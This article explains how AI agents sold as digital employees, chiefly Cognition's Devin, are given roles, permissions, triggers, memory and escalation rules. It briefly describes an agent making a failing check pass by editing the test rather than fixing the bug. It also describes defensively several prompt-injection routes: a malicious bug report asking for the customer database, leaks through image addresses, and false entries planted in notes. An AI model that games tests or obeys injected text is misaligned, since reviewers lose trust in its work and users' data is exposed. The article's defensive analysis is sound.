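# AI agents sold as digital employees: how their roles, permissions and escalation rules are set

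## What it means to sell an AI agent as an employee

A digital employee is an AI agent sold as a worker who fills a job, often with a name, a job title and a price that the seller compares with a salary. Companies have sold such agents since 2024 as software engineers, sales representatives and customer support staff. An early, well-known example is Devin, which the American company Cognition presented in March 2024 as an "AI software engineer".

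A digital employee uses much the same technology as a coding assistant. The coding assistant stops when it finishes its task, but the digital employee has a standing role, meaning that it takes on work as it arises, with no fixed end point. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the agent may access or change, what triggers it to start work, and when it must involve a person. Vendors and buyers set these rules partly through software settings and partly through written instructions, which are not equally reliable.

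### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in and produces text, but on its own it cannot open a file, send an email or recall what happened yesterday. An agent is a model joined to software, usually called the harness, that turns its output into actions. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, tools, context management and guardrails around a model as the harness. Researchers have not agreed on one definition, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out, but in most accounts the model supplies the reasoning and the harness supplies the tools and constraints.

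Suppose a programmer types "fix this bug" and pastes in an error message. The harness sends the model that text and a list of tools, which are actions the model can request, such as reading a file or running the tests. The model replies with a request to open the file named in the error message, and the harness opens it and sends back the contents. The model then requests an edit, then a test run, and the harness carries out each one. The loop continues until the job looks complete. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes this loop, in which the harness also chooses what goes into the model's limited input and holds back certain actions until a person confirms them.

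A session is one continuous run of an agent, with its own working context. When it ends, the model keeps nothing from it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that any long-term memory is stored in the harness. That memory reaches the model again only if the harness feeds it back in.

The model never accesses files directly. Every action it takes passes through ordinary software, which can block it. For this reason, *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends running the sensitive parts of a job in ordinary code and not relying on what the model says about them.

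### One request and a standing role

*Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) divides an explicit order to a coding agent into four parts: the task, with its scope and success criteria; the authority, meaning the files the agent may modify and the commands it may run; the work it hands back, with evidence such as test results; and the review through which somebody accepts that work. An order to fix a single bug is nearly complete as given, and a careful programmer could write down all four parts in a few minutes.

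Now change the order to "look after the bug channel", where the channel is a chat room in which staff and customers report faults. Nobody can write down even the first part, because most of the bugs have not happened yet. The new order leaves at least these things undecided:

- What starts the work. It could be every new message, or only messages from paying customers, or nine o'clock each morning. A trigger is an event or a time that starts the agent without a person asking.
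- Which messages are the agent's business. A report of a crash clearly is. A demand for a refund because of the crash may not be. The task boundary is the line between work the agent should take on and work it should refuse, ignore or pass on.
- What it may read, change or send. A permission is a technical right to do one of these things in a given system. Reading the code, editing it and releasing the edited version to customers need three different permissions.
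- Whose account it uses. The agent identity is the account under which the agent acts, either its own or a person's. An agent that borrows an engineer's account will usually get everything the engineer can reach, and its actions will appear in the logs under the engineer's name.
- What it carries over from Monday to Tuesday. Persistent memory consists of notes or records that the agent can read in later sessions. Without it the agent may investigate the same fault twice. With it, one mistaken note can spoil a week of work.
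- When it must stop. An escalation rule is a condition under which the agent must stop and bring in a person.

The role description is the text and settings that define what the agent is for, what it should do and what it should leave alone. Even a narrow role can take a lot of detail to describe. *AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025), a single-author proposal for standard labels on AI agents, gives the example of a hypothetical financial firm that uses an agent for its quarterly regulatory reports. The agent may read certain financial databases and write to draft report templates, but its role excludes real-time trading decisions and access to customer data. As the deadline approaches, its permissions expand to include the official reporting system, with mandatory human review. They shrink again after the report is submitted.

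Job adverts for people are far vaguer than those for AI agents. *Submitting to Authority* (Wernerfelt, 2025) quotes one in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted a secretary to "assist with conference and event planning", which could mean booking hotel rooms or a great deal more. A new secretary fills such gaps by asking, watching colleagues and knowing roughly what secretaries do not do, but a buyer cannot count on an agent to do any of this.

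### Simon's model of employment

Economists have a theory of why people accept such an open arrangement. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) distinguishes sales contracts from employment contracts. In a sales contract, the two sides agree in advance on the worker's action, *x*, and its price. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and a set of possible actions, and the employer chooses *x* from that set later. *Authority inside the firm* (Baudry and Tinel, 2004) quotes Simon's definition of authority, which exists when the worker "permits" the employer "to select x".

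Employers have reason to wait before choosing a worker's action because the value of each action is uncertain. *雇用契約は売買契約とどう違うのか* (鵜野, 2020), a Japanese review, derives this formally. The employer's satisfaction is F₁(x) − a₁w, the value of action *x* minus the burden of the wage *w*. The worker's is F₂(x) + a₂w, where F₂ is normally negative because work is unpleasant. Weighting the employer's satisfaction by a₂ and the worker's by a₁, then adding them, cancels the wage and gives a joint value T(x) = a₂F₁(x) + a₁F₂(x). Under the best sales contract, the parties agree on the single action with the highest expected T. Under an employment contract, the employer waits until the values are known and then chooses the action in *X* with the highest F₁.

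In an invented example with both weights set at 1, fixing bugs is always worth 10 a day to the employer, while writing tests is worth 0 on half of all days and 16 on the other half. A sales contract would commit the worker to fixing bugs, which yields 10 a day. An employer who can wait to choose each day's task until its value is known gets 10 on the poor days and 16 on the good ones, or 13 on average. The two sides can share the extra 3 through the wage, but the gain disappears if a day of tests is more than 6 units worse for the worker than a day of bugs. Simon likewise finds that employment is favoured by greater uncertainty and by a worker who is fairly indifferent among the actions in *X*.

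A digital employee fits the first half of the model, since its buyer pays for a range of work and finds out later which work is needed. It fits the rest badly. The worker in the model accepts that range, *X*, in exchange for a wage and wants it limited, because an employer who has already settled the wage has every reason to choose the action that suits the employer alone. An agent does not bargain over *X* and has no wage to weigh against it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) discusses the related idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a subordinate follows without thinking them over. According to the paper, safety training and system instructions define this zone in current AI systems, and the system complies with anything that does not break a hard rule. The vendor and the buyer have therefore set *X*, and they limit it to protect the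 buyer rather than the worker.

In Simon's model the boss picks *x*, but in the bug channel the AI model picks it when a message triggers the agent at three in the morning. Simon did allow a contract to leave some terms to the worker's discretion, and most of an agent's daily decisions fall into that category when it has a standing role. Wernerfelt's secretary can also ask to be excused from an order because of a bad back or a child's appointment, and the boss learns something useful about the order from the request. An agent has no such personal reasons to object, so if the buyer wants it to object to a doubtful order, someone has to build that in.

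Software settings define part of the boundary of *X* for an agent, and prose defines the rest.

### Enforced and instructed limits

An enforced limit is one that software applies whatever the model decides. An instructed limit is one written in the agent's instructions, and it holds only if the model follows it. Cognition's *Devin June '24 Product Update* (2024) introduced one of each. Customers could now write "Playbooks", documents that give Devin the steps of a recurring task along with its guardrails, and a guardrail of this sort is an instructed limit. They could also hand over passwords and keys through a "Secrets manager" and revoke them at any time. An agent without the password cannot log in, however good its reasons seem, so withholding the password is an enforced limit. (Revoking it later is a little weaker, since a copy may survive in a file until someone changes the password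 itself.)

An instructed limit can fail because the model misreads it or because the harness drops it from a crowded context. An outsider may also get the model to ignore it through prompt injection, which is text that the agent reads as data but treats as instructions. In the bug channel, this might be a fault report that ends with a line telling the agent to post the contents of the customer database for "debugging". The model can confuse the report with its instructions because it receives both as text. An enforced limit does not prevent this confusion, but it limits the damage, since an agent without permission to read the customer database cannot post its contents.

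Some limits on an agent are hard to enforce, because software can easily check whether an agent may open a database but has a much harder time checking whether a reply to a customer is fair. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) makes the general point that constraining everything an agent might do is difficult, while constraining its access to resources is more tractable. Grogan's financial agent has limits of both kinds. The firm can enforce the ban on customer data by withholding access, and it can keep the agent out of the trading system. But permissions can't stop the agent from recommending a trade in a report, so the ban on recommending trades is only an instruction.

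Some escalation rules are enforced by software, and others depend on the model's judgement. An autonomy mode is a setting that determines which actions need human approval, and it is enforced if the harness holds those actions until somebody approves them. An instruction such as "Ask a colleague if the customer seems upset" works only if the model notices that the customer is upset. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the agent acts freely inside an authorised set of actions, asks at the edge of it, and escalates or abstains outside it. Because natural language seldom marks the edge clearly, the scheme also has a probabilistic version, in which an action *a* goes ahead only if the estimated probability that it is authorised reaches a threshold α(R(*a*)), which never falls as the severity R(*a*) rises. Labelling a fault report might require a hypothetical 70%, and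 deleting a database 99.9%. Software can enforce the threshold, but the estimate may come from a model's own judgement, in which case an agent that is confidently wrong about its authority will still be allowed to act.

### The market since 2024

AI agents were given job titles before they were given standing roles. Wu (2024) announced Devin on 12 March 2024 in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, calling it a "tireless, skilled teammate" and putting the waiting list under the heading "Hire Devin". The agent had a command line, a code editor and a browser inside a sandbox, a computer closed off from the customer's own machines. Wu's evidence was of single tasks. By Cognition's own measurement, Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a test of real problems from open-source projects, against 1.96% for the previous best system. He added that it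 had done jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, which in Simon's terms is a market in sales contracts.

Within months, Cognition added features suited to a continuing job. From June 2024, a failed software build or a newly assigned ticket could start Devin without anyone asking, and a store of "Knowledge" kept a customer's documentation and tips from one session to the next. Cognition compared preparing Devin this way to onboarding a new engineer. Devin went on general sale on 10 December 2024, a week after Cognition had invited customers to work with it "just as you would with human teammates".

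Other vendors applied the same idea to other jobs. Artisan and 11x gave their agents, Ava and Alice, the title of sales development representative, the junior job of finding potential customers and writing to them first. In customer support, agents such as Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce answer questions and hand some conversations to a person.

By 2026 the idea was no longer limited to particular occupations. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026), a survey by researchers at Tencent and several universities, names the latest stage of that shift after OpenClaw, an agent system that works in a persistent workspace. The workspace holds files, browsers, logs and permissions that remain after a task ends, and the agent adds reusable procedures, which the survey calls skills. Neither the workspace nor the skills are specific to one occupation, so a vendor can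 sell much the same system under many job titles by changing the role description. Workday and Microsoft have begun to offer software that companies use to register and supervise their agents, somewhat as a personnel department keeps track of staff.

### What the label tells a buyer

When a vendor calls its product an employee, the buyer learns what kind of work the vendor has in mind, that the work is meant to continue, and which salary the vendor wants the price compared with. The label doesn't settle any of the undecided items in the bug channel, and two products with the title "AI engineer" may differ completely in what they can delete.

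The word "employee" also carries assumptions from human employment that don't hold for an agent. Baudry and Tinel attribute employees' obedience largely to two things. The employer owns the equipment and can cut the worker off from it, and so from an income. The law also imposes a duty of loyalty, and an employer can recover damages from an employee who breaks it. An agent has no income to lose and no money to pay damages with, and the buyer's contract is with the vendor, for software. The buyer therefore has to rely on permissions, instructions and the terms of that contract for the control an employer gets from dependence and employment law.

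An agent's behavior can also change while its role description stays the same, because the vendor may update the model or the harness. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* describes harnesses as transient, with parts that are dropped as models improve, and reports that developers increasingly train models together with particular harnesses. Enforced limits should still hold after an update if the vendor leaves them alone, but limits set through instructions need to be tested again.

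## Devin: how an AI software engineer's access is limited

Devin's sandbox is a virtual computer, normally run by Cognition, that holds copies of the customer's code. Cognition's manual is detailed enough to distinguish the limits Devin is told to follow from those that are enforced. However, the manual describes how the vendor says the controls should behave, and an outside test might find that they behave differently.

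### A role description made of text

Cognition's *Devin Docs*, the index to the manual, lists four kinds of text that tell Devin what to do: Knowledge, playbooks, skills and AGENTS.md files. Knowledge and playbooks date from 2024. A skill is a procedure, such as the steps for testing or releasing a program, that engineers keep in a file alongside the code. An AGENTS.md file gives background and instructions for one repository, a project's shared store of code.

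The differences between Devin's playbooks, Knowledge entries and skills are shrinking. According to Cognition's release notes, *2026* (2026), the company began turning playbooks into skills in October, one account at a time. Accounts created from 24 October have no playbooks. Some Knowledge entries have also become skills.

If the owner of the bug channel writes "leave the billing code alone" in any of these places, the rule is only an instructed limit. The harness automatically inserts only the first 16 KiB of AGENTS.md (somewhat under 3,000 words of English), so a prohibition further down may not reach the model unless Devin opens the file.

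Devin can also help write its own role description. When the product went on general sale in 2024, Cognition advised customers to accept the Knowledge entries that Devin suggested. Since 19 October 2026, according to Cognition, Devin can propose changes to an organisation's shared skills even if the person who started the session lacks permission to edit them, but an admin must approve the changes. For personal skills, users can turn on automatic approval, which lets Devin save and update their skills without asking.

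### Network, tools and code

The main enforced limits on Devin are in a security profile, a named set of restrictions that an admin writes once and attaches to many sessions. Each restriction is optional, and a profile limits only what it configures.

The network policy lists the destinations that the session's machine may contact. According to Cognition's November 2026 description, the software blocks every other outgoing connection, whether it comes from a typed command, the browser, a package installer or a script. Admins can list hostnames or IP address ranges. An asterisk matches any characters, including dots, so `*.example.com` covers `eu.files.example.com` as well as `files.example.com`. The policy automatically allows a few destinations that Devin needs to work, such as the proxy leading to the customer's repositories.

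A bug report containing malicious instructions may still fool the model when it is posted in the bug channel, but the policy blocks any connection to the attacker's website. The policy checks only where data goes, so if the list of allowed sites includes one where anyone can upload files, customer records can leak through that site.

Stolen data can also leak without going through Devin's machine. If Devin's message includes an image whose web address contains the data, the reader's browser sends the data out when it fetches the image. On 11 November 2026, Cognition added an option to block external images and some previews until the reader clicks on them.

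Devin reaches many outside services, such as error trackers and databases, through tool servers, which are programs that give an agent a set of actions over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. By default, a session can use every server the organisation has installed, but a profile can limit it to a list. Cognition keeps that list separate from the network policy. Devin can reach a listed server even if its address is missing from the network allowlist, and it can't use an unlisted server even if the address is there. An admin who audits only the network allowlist will therefore miss some of the outside services Devin can reach.

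What a tool server can do also depends on the account it uses. Cognition offers two arrangements for servers that require a login. The shared arrangement uses the same account for every member's sessions, so the company recommends a service account, which is created for software, rather than a person's own. The personal arrangement has each member log in separately. Colleagues can still write to a member's session and so use that member's login, and Cognition warns customers not to treat this arrangement as a security boundary. For production databases, it advises using a database user with read-only or other restricted rights. The database itself enforces that limit, so it holds even if the Devin settings are wrong.

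Since 12 November 2026, admins have also been able to set each tool on a server to Allow, Needs approval or Block. For example, they could let Devin search an issue tracker freely, require approval before it posts a comment, and block deletion. Needs approval is therefore an enforced escalation rule. However, each setting applies to the whole tool. If one tool can run any database query, allowing Devin to read data with it also allows Devin to delete data, and only the restricted database user's permissions prevent the deletion.

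Devin gets and changes code through Git, a version-control system. The August 2026 edition of Cognition's *Security Profiles* lists two levels of Git access. A read-only session can copy a repository and fetch updates. A full session can also push branches, which are separate lines of edits, and open pull requests, which are proposals to merge those edits into another branch, usually the main one.

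Devin's machine may also hold a token for GitHub, the code-hosting service. This credential lets Devin call GitHub's programming interface directly and use features beyond git itself. A profile can remove the token, and Devin can still work with repositories through the git connection. An admin can save a profile that keeps the token only if the profile also grants full git access and, where it has a network policy, allows `api.github.com`. The requirement for full git access presumably exists because a session with read-only git access might otherwise use the token to open a pull request.

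Finally, Devin has management tools that let a session start and message child sessions, edit Knowledge and playbooks, and change schedules. A profile can make these tools read-only. This enforced limit protects the limits that are set only by instructions. Without it, a session misled by a poisoned fault report might copy the attacker's sentence into Knowledge, and later sessions would read it as guidance from the company.

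### Secrets

Customers store passwords and keys separately from the security profile. Each secret has a scope, which can be the whole organisation, one person's sessions, one repository, one session, or one Devin Bot (a configured Devin with its own settings). Cognition suggests giving Devin its own account on each service, with an address like `devin@company.com`, so the customer can limit or close that account without affecting an employee's.

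The harness passes a secret to the command or tool that needs it rather than loading it into every command line. By default, all members of an organisation can use its shared secrets in their sessions. The standard Member role also lets them create, edit and delete those secrets, though enterprise customers can remove this permission. An optional setting requires a person's approval before each use of a secret, but it is off by default.

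A secret can also carry a note. One of Cognition's sample notes tells Devin to use a key only in production, not in staging or development. The note is only an instruction, so a customer who wants the restriction enforced should create a key that the service accepts only in production.

An automation is a standing instruction to start Devin when some event occurs, and a small script can run before it. According to Cognition, attaching a secret, such as a service's key, to this script does not let the script contact the service. An admin has to allow the service's address separately.

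### Which profile applies

An admin puts a profile into effect by binding it to something. In November 2026 Cognition recognised five levels, from broadest to narrowest:

1. The enterprise default applies to new sessions in every organisation of a large customer.
2. The organisation default applies to new sessions in one of those organisations.
3. The automations default applies to sessions that automations start there.
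4. A profile on a single automation applies to the sessions it starts.
5. A profile on a single session applies to that session.

At each level, someone can pick a profile, choose "no profile", or use the setting from the level above. The choice at the most specific level applies, so a profile on one automation normally replaces the organisation's default entirely. Child sessions follow the same chain as their parent, so Devin can't avoid a restriction by handing work to another session.

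Every profile is either recommended or mandatory. With recommended profiles, the narrowest choice applies. Below a mandatory profile, the software ignores a choice of "no profile", and if somebody picks a different profile, it keeps only the access that both profiles allow.

The following example uses invented values. A company has a mandatory enterprise profile. One of its teams runs an automation on the bug channel and gives it a recommended profile. The team's profile is stricter in most respects, but it lists `files.example.net` and Stripe, a payment service, neither of which the enterprise has approved. Sentry tracks software errors, Datadog monitors running systems and Linear tracks tickets.

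| Right | Enterprise profile (mandatory) | Bug-channel profile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | `*.internal.example.com`, `registry.npmjs.org`, `api.github.com` | `logs.internal.example.com`, `registry.npmjs.org`, `files.example.net` | `logs.internal.example.com`, `registry.npmjs.org` |
| Tool servers | Sentry, Datadog, Linear | Sentry, Linear, Stripe | Sentry, Linear |
| Git access | Full | Read-only | Read-only |
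| GitHub token | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Devin's management tools | Read and write | Read-only | Read-only |

The combined profile keeps only the network hosts and tool servers that both profiles' lists permit. `logs.internal.example.com` stays because the wildcard in the enterprise's list covers it. The enterprise doesn't allow `files.example.net` and the team doesn't allow `api.github.com`, so both are dropped. One profile gives full Git access and the other read-only, so the result is read-only. The token stays only if both profiles keep it, and the management tools allow changes only if both profiles do. None of these operations can return more than the enterprise's own grant, so no profile lower down can widen it.

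The resulting agent can read the code, look up an error in Sentry and file a ticket in Linear, but it can't push a fix. It can use Sentry and Linear without entries in the network row because both are listed tool servers. If the team wanted Devin to push fixes, it could set git access to full in its own profile, since min(full, full) is full.

If the enterprise had marked its profile as recommended, the team's profile would have replaced it. The agent would then have had access to everything in the third column, including `files.example.net` and Stripe.

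An automation can also have its own network policy and selection of tool servers. The software allows only what both these settings and the result above permit, so the settings can narrow access further but never widen it.

### Whose authority Devin uses

An automation starts sessions without a person present, so their access rights must be chosen in advance. In autumn 2026, Cognition required anyone creating an automation through its API to choose one of three identities for its sessions. The "creator" option gives them the rights of the person who made the automation. The "organization" option uses the organisation's automation identity. The "service user" option runs them as a named software account with its own roles and usage limits.

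An automation that runs with its creator's rights can do anything that employee can do inside Devin, and it depends on that employee's access, which matters when people change jobs. Running it under an organisation identity avoids this, but could let a junior member write an automation that does things she is not allowed to do herself. To prevent that, if the organisation has a default service user for its automations, Cognition requires anyone who saves one under "organization" to already hold all of that account's permissions. Running an automation as a different service user requires the right to manage that user, and binding a security profile to the automation requires a further permission.

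On GitHub, Devin uses the rights that the customer granted when connecting the service, whoever is running the session. Cognition stated this more explicitly in the March 2026 edition of its instructions, which said that Devin does not mirror its user's permissions. Under this rule, an engineer with read-only access to a repository could ask Devin to push a branch to it. Customers can reduce this risk by connecting only selected repositories, and enterprise customers can also decide which of their organisations may use each repository.

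For automations that work through Slack, Cognition by default lets anyone in the company's connected Slack workspaces reply in an existing session. A colleague without a Devin account can therefore redirect work that runs on the organisation's authority. Admins can restrict replies to people with linked Devin accounts, or also allow them from outsiders who share a channel with the company. Neither setting changes who can start the automation.

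### Asking for more access

Devin can read its own network allowlist. When it is blocked because a destination isn't on the list, it asks for access, and approval adds the destination for that session. A mandatory profile still limits what approval can unblock. In the example above, if Devin asked for `docs.internal.example.com`, which the team's profile omits but the enterprise's allows, a person could approve the request and the connection would work. If Devin asked for `files.example.net`, the connection would stay blocked even after approval. People can therefore widen a recommended network list one request at a time, but only within the limits of the mandatory one.

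When Devin needs a password or key it doesn't have, it puts a card in the conversation where the user can enter it. The secret lasts only for that session unless the option to save it for future sessions is on. Cognition notes that Devin can preselect this option and tells users to check it before submitting. A user in a hurry could easily save a secret they meant to share for only one session.

Lasting changes to Devin's access require more senior people. According to Cognition, an organisation's admins manage its profiles by default and enterprise admins manage enterprise profiles, but a customer can delegate this work to a security team. Members without this permission can't pick or change a profile, though they can see whether one applies to their session and what network access it allows. Adding a custom tool server requires a separate permission, and connecting another repository requires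 a GitHub admin.

All these approvals are useful only if the person answering reads the request. Permission cards in Slack had no Deny button beside Approve until 9 November 2026. Three days later, Cognition began combining requests of the same kind, so one card can now list several network destinations. This makes the conversation tidier, but it probably also makes it easier to approve a bad destination listed among good ones without checking it.

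### Pull requests and branch protection

In October 2025, Cognition said that Devin normally submits code by opening a pull request, which human engineers review before deciding whether to merge it. It added that the same branch protections apply to Devin as to any human engineer.

Branch protection rules, which are set on the code-hosting service, limit Devin only if the customer has turned them on. An old edition of GitHub's *Defining the mergeability of pull requests* explains two of them. Required reviews make a pull request collect a set number of approvals before anyone can merge it into the protected branch, and branch restrictions limit who can push there. Cognition recommends protecting the main branch so that required checks pass "before Devin can merge changes", which implies that Devin can merge where no rule prevents it. For customers who host GitHub themselves, Cognition asks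 for a token with read and write access to repository contents and pull requests. On an unprotected branch, then, human review depends on the team choosing to do it, unless the customer sets a rule that requires it.

Customers can also choose whether Devin opens pull requests under its own name or under the name of the person whose session it is. This affects who must review the code, because GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests. When Devin is the author, the engineer who asked for the change can give the one required approval, and nobody else has to look at it. Using the engineer's name means a second person must approve the change, which is a stronger check but makes it harder to tell later which code an agent wrote.

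Automatic checks offer less protection when an agent can edit the tests. A required check usually runs the tests in the pull request, so Devin may make a failing check pass by fixing the bug or by altering the test, and a reviewer has to notice which it did. Cognition has found that reviewing code, rather than writing it, is now the bottleneck in its own work with agents, and it uses a product called Devin Review on every pull request. Devin can fix the faults that Devin Review finds, so the engineer who approves the result may be the only person involved and may have a lot of tidy-looking code to read.

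Pull requests cover only changes to code. Devin can also act directly, for instance by calling a company's payment system from the command line, and no reviewer sees that action before it happens. Cognition named two safeguards in October 2025. A person must first supply the credentials and then instruct Devin to take the action. Only the first is enforced. Once the payment key is in the shared store, the customer relies on the model to wait for an instruction, unless someone has required approval for each use of the key or blocked the payment system's address.

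### Where the limits stop

A profile has no effect until someone binds it to a level of the hierarchy. If no level has one, sessions are limited only by the customer's choice of repositories and secrets, the settings on individual tools, and any limits the outside services apply. Even a mandatory profile can leave gaps, because every restriction in it is optional. For example, a profile that sets only the git level sets no minimum restriction on network access.

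Recommended profiles are designed to let people lower down choose another profile or none at all. Doing so requires permission to manage profiles, so an ordinary member cannot opt out of the default. The risk is that an admin will switch the profile off for one awkward automation and forget to restore it. Cognition suggests starting with a recommended profile and making it mandatory once the allowlists cover what teams legitimately need. That seems sensible, provided someone sets a date for making it mandatory.

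Changes to restrictions can also take effect late, because a session updates them only when it starts, wakes from sleep or reboots. If an admin removes a host from a profile at noon, a session that has been running since morning can still reach it. The delay matters more for a standing role than for a single bug fix, since the session may stay awake for a long time. An admin who needs the change at once has to reboot the session or cancel the credential at the service that issued it. The network policy on an automation is a partial exception. Cognition announced on 2 November 2026 that edits to it now apply to running sessions, although according to the profile documentation at the end of that month, they still took effect at the next start or wake.

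Some customers run Devin on their own machines through a product called Devin Outposts. Cognition still enforces the limits on tool servers, git access, the GitHub token and the management tools from its own cloud, but it doesn't install a firewall on the customer's machines. It publishes the network policy to the customer's control software, and the customer has to apply it. Until then, a session can reach whatever the machine can reach, even under a mandatory profile. The requests described above can mislead people here too, because approving one updates the policy in Devin but doesn't change the customer's network.

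Sessions start from a snapshot, a saved image of a machine with the project's software already installed. Building a snapshot often requires downloading packages from sites that a strict profile would block, so Cognition lets admins set a separate default for builds. This default replaces the session rules even when the enterprise's profile is mandatory, and admins can set it to no profile. Only the network part of a profile applies to builds, because a build runs the customer's setup commands and not Devin. A malicious package installed during a loosely restricted build will already be on the machine when a tightly restricted session starts, although the session's network policy still limits where the package can send data.

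## Devin on permanent duty: schedules, triggers and memory

When a Devin session runs out of things to do, its machine goes to sleep. According to Cognition, this happens after five idle minutes by default, and a sleeping session uses none of the customer's allowance. But the bug channel stays open all night. To cover it, Cognition needs a way to start or wake a session at the right moment, and a way for each session to find out what earlier ones did.

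### What starts the work

In the September 2026 edition of Cognition's *Automations*, the guide to Devin's standing instructions, an automation consists of a trigger, optional conditions and an action. The triggers come from these places:

- **The clock.** A schedule can repeat every hour, day or week, or follow a custom pattern. It can also fire once at a chosen time and then switch itself off.
- **Slack, the workplace chat service.** A new message in a chosen channel can start Devin, and so can a particular emoji. A team might agree that putting a siren on a message means "investigate this".
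- **Code and tickets.** On GitHub, the trigger can be a comment, a pull request, a review, a push or the end of an automatic check. In Linear, it can be a new ticket, a new label, or a change of status, priority or assignee.
- **A webhook.** This is a web address to which another program sends a message when something happens. A monitoring system can use one to start Devin when errors rise. Each webhook has a secret, and Cognition rejects calls without it.

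An automation can have several triggers, any of which will start it. The owner can add conditions that limit which events count. For example, the software can be told to ignore automatic checks that passed, or comments that don't begin with "/devin". The software enforces these limits on what Devin responds to. Cognition also offers an "LLM filter", which presumably uses a language model to decide whether an event qualifies. If so, that part of the task boundary again depends on a model's judgment.

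The choice of trigger also determines who can start Devin working. In February 2026, Cognition said that Devin investigated the company's own bugs when somebody added the "Bug" label to a ticket in Linear, so a person had already judged that the ticket described a bug. When an automation fires on every message in a channel, nobody makes that judgment first. On GitHub, automations fire only for private repositories unless an admin extends them to public ones, where anyone on the internet can leave a comment.

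When an automation starts a session, the harness adds the text of the event to the owner's prompt. Devin then doesn't need to look up the message, but this also exposes it to prompt injection. Cognition recommends narrow conditions for public repositories and a network policy for any automation that reads untrusted text.

Some triggers are built into Devin. By default, it resumes work when automatic checks fail on one of its pull requests, and organisation admins have been able to turn this off only since 13 November 2026.

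### A new session or an old one

An automation can start a new session for each event or send the event to an existing session. If three people report the same fault in one morning, three new sessions would each read the code from scratch and might post three diagnoses. A single long-running session would still have the first report in its context when the second arrived.

Continuing an old session uses more of the customer's allowance as the conversation gets longer, and Cognition advises customers to keep sessions short and avoid mixing tasks. A mistaken conclusion from Monday may also still be in the context on Thursday, whereas a new session might reach the right one.

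On 9 October 2026, Cognition shortened the period in which a customer can resume a sleeping session from 30 days to 14 (Cognition, 2026). A job that runs on the first of each month therefore can't rely on resuming the same session unless something else wakes it in between. People can still read the old session's history, but new work has to start in a new session. Since 16 November, tagging Devin in a Slack thread whose session has expired starts a new one instead of failing.

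### Notes between runs

Most scheduled work starts a new session each time, so anything worth remembering has to be written down. Cognition added a way to do this in March 2026, along with the ability for Devin to schedule its own sessions. Cognition's *Devin can now Schedule Devins* (2026) gives an example using feature flags, which are switches in a program that turn a feature on for some or all customers. Once everybody has the feature, the switch is no longer needed. A user asks Devin to find flags that have been fully on for more than two weeks, open pull requests to remove them and tell their owners. If the user likes the result, they write "Schedule this for every Monday at 9am", and Devin creates the schedule.

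In each run, Devin can read the notes from the previous run and add new ones. In another of Cognition's examples, Devin compiles release notes every Friday and uses its notes to avoid summarising the same pull request twice. In a third, it reads a channel of feature requests each morning, keeps track of the messages it has processed and points out recurring requests.

A mistake in these notes can be hard to spot. If Devin records that it has covered every pull request up to Friday when it stopped at Wednesday, next week's session will start from Friday and miss two days of changes. Devin could catch the gap by comparing the published notes with the repository, but it may not do so unless told to. Cognition claimed that a scheduled Devin becomes more useful the longer it runs, because its notes accumulate. That may be true of recurring feature requests, but the company published no measurements,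 and old notes can go out of date.

### Reminders that Devin sets for itself

On 11 November 2026, Cognition announced that Devin can set reminders to wake itself up. Reminders also work in sessions started by automations or service users, where there may be no person watching. Since 12 November, sessions have shown a "Reminder set" row with the time or schedule and a link to the reminder.

A reminder is useful when the next step depends on waiting. If Devin releases a fix to a test system at four in the afternoon, it can now pause overnight and check at nine the next morning whether the errors have stopped, so a person doesn't have to remember to do it.

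Because Devin can set its own reminders, including recurring ones, the triggers approved by the automation's owner are no longer a complete list of what can start work. If somebody tells Devin to "keep an eye on" a fault, it could set a daily reminder and might still be checking long after the fault is gone. Anyone who opens the session can see the reminder as a row there. Cognition did not announce a limit on how many reminders a session may set, so a buyer who needs one should ask.

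### One bug report through Auto-triage

Auto-triage, which Cognition launched on 18 May 2026, combines triggers, a long-running session and notes. Cognition's *Introducing Auto-Triage* (2026) invites customers to give Devin "an ongoing responsibility". To set it up, the owner adds Devin to a Slack channel, picks a template and saves it. The owner can also write a setup prompt, for instance telling Devin to investigate only reports that include an error log.

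The following example of how one report goes through the system is based on Cognition's June 2026 description and its later account of Devin's behaviour in Slack. The times and the second message are invented.

At 9:10 a support worker writes that the billing service has been returning 401s all morning. (A 401 is the web's error code for a request without a valid login.) The harness adds an eyes emoji to the message before any model has processed it, so the emoji shows the support worker only that the message has arrived.

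The message then goes to the parent, a long-running Devin session that receives everything posted in the channel. The parent has a scratchpad, a persistent file of notes that survives when the session restarts. It lists recently handled reports, with the time and reporter of each, and known duplicates. It also has a routing table that matches areas of the code with the people who own them. The parent looks for an earlier report of the same problem and has to decide between three possibilities:

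- The message needs no action, because it's a joke, a thank-you or a conversation between colleagues. Devin removes the emoji and says nothing.
- It describes a fault that Devin is already tracking. The parent links it to the earlier thread.
- It describes a new fault. The parent starts a child session to investigate.

The scratchpad has no entry about billing, so the parent starts a child. The child reads the relevant code and, if the customer has connected Datadog or Sentry, looks through the logs and error reports. At 9:22 it reports in the thread that yesterday's release caused the problem by changing how the billing service checks logins. It tags Priya, whom the routing table lists as the owner of that code. When the fix is clear, Devin can also open a pull request.

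Priya replies that she has moved to another team and that Tom now handles billing. The parent updates the routing table, so the next billing fault should go to Tom.

At 9:25 somebody else writes that customers can't download their invoices. The message shares no words with the first one, but the parent has to work out whether they have the same cause. If it treats one fault as two, the company pays for an unnecessary investigation. The opposite mistake is worse because a second fault filed under the first may get no investigation. The harness guarantees only that the parent receives the message, so the decision depends on the model.

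Priya's correction also changed Devin's role description. Nobody with admin rights approved it, and Cognition describes no approval step for the scratchpad. This is convenient when the correction is right, but it also means that an engineer tired of billing faults could offload them with one sentence, and that an outsider who can post in the channel might try to plant a false entry.

Cognition said at launch that Auto-triage ran in a "network-sandboxed" environment with extra protection against prompt injection. A month later, its documentation still advised customers to consider turning on a network policy, so the default settings may not block much.

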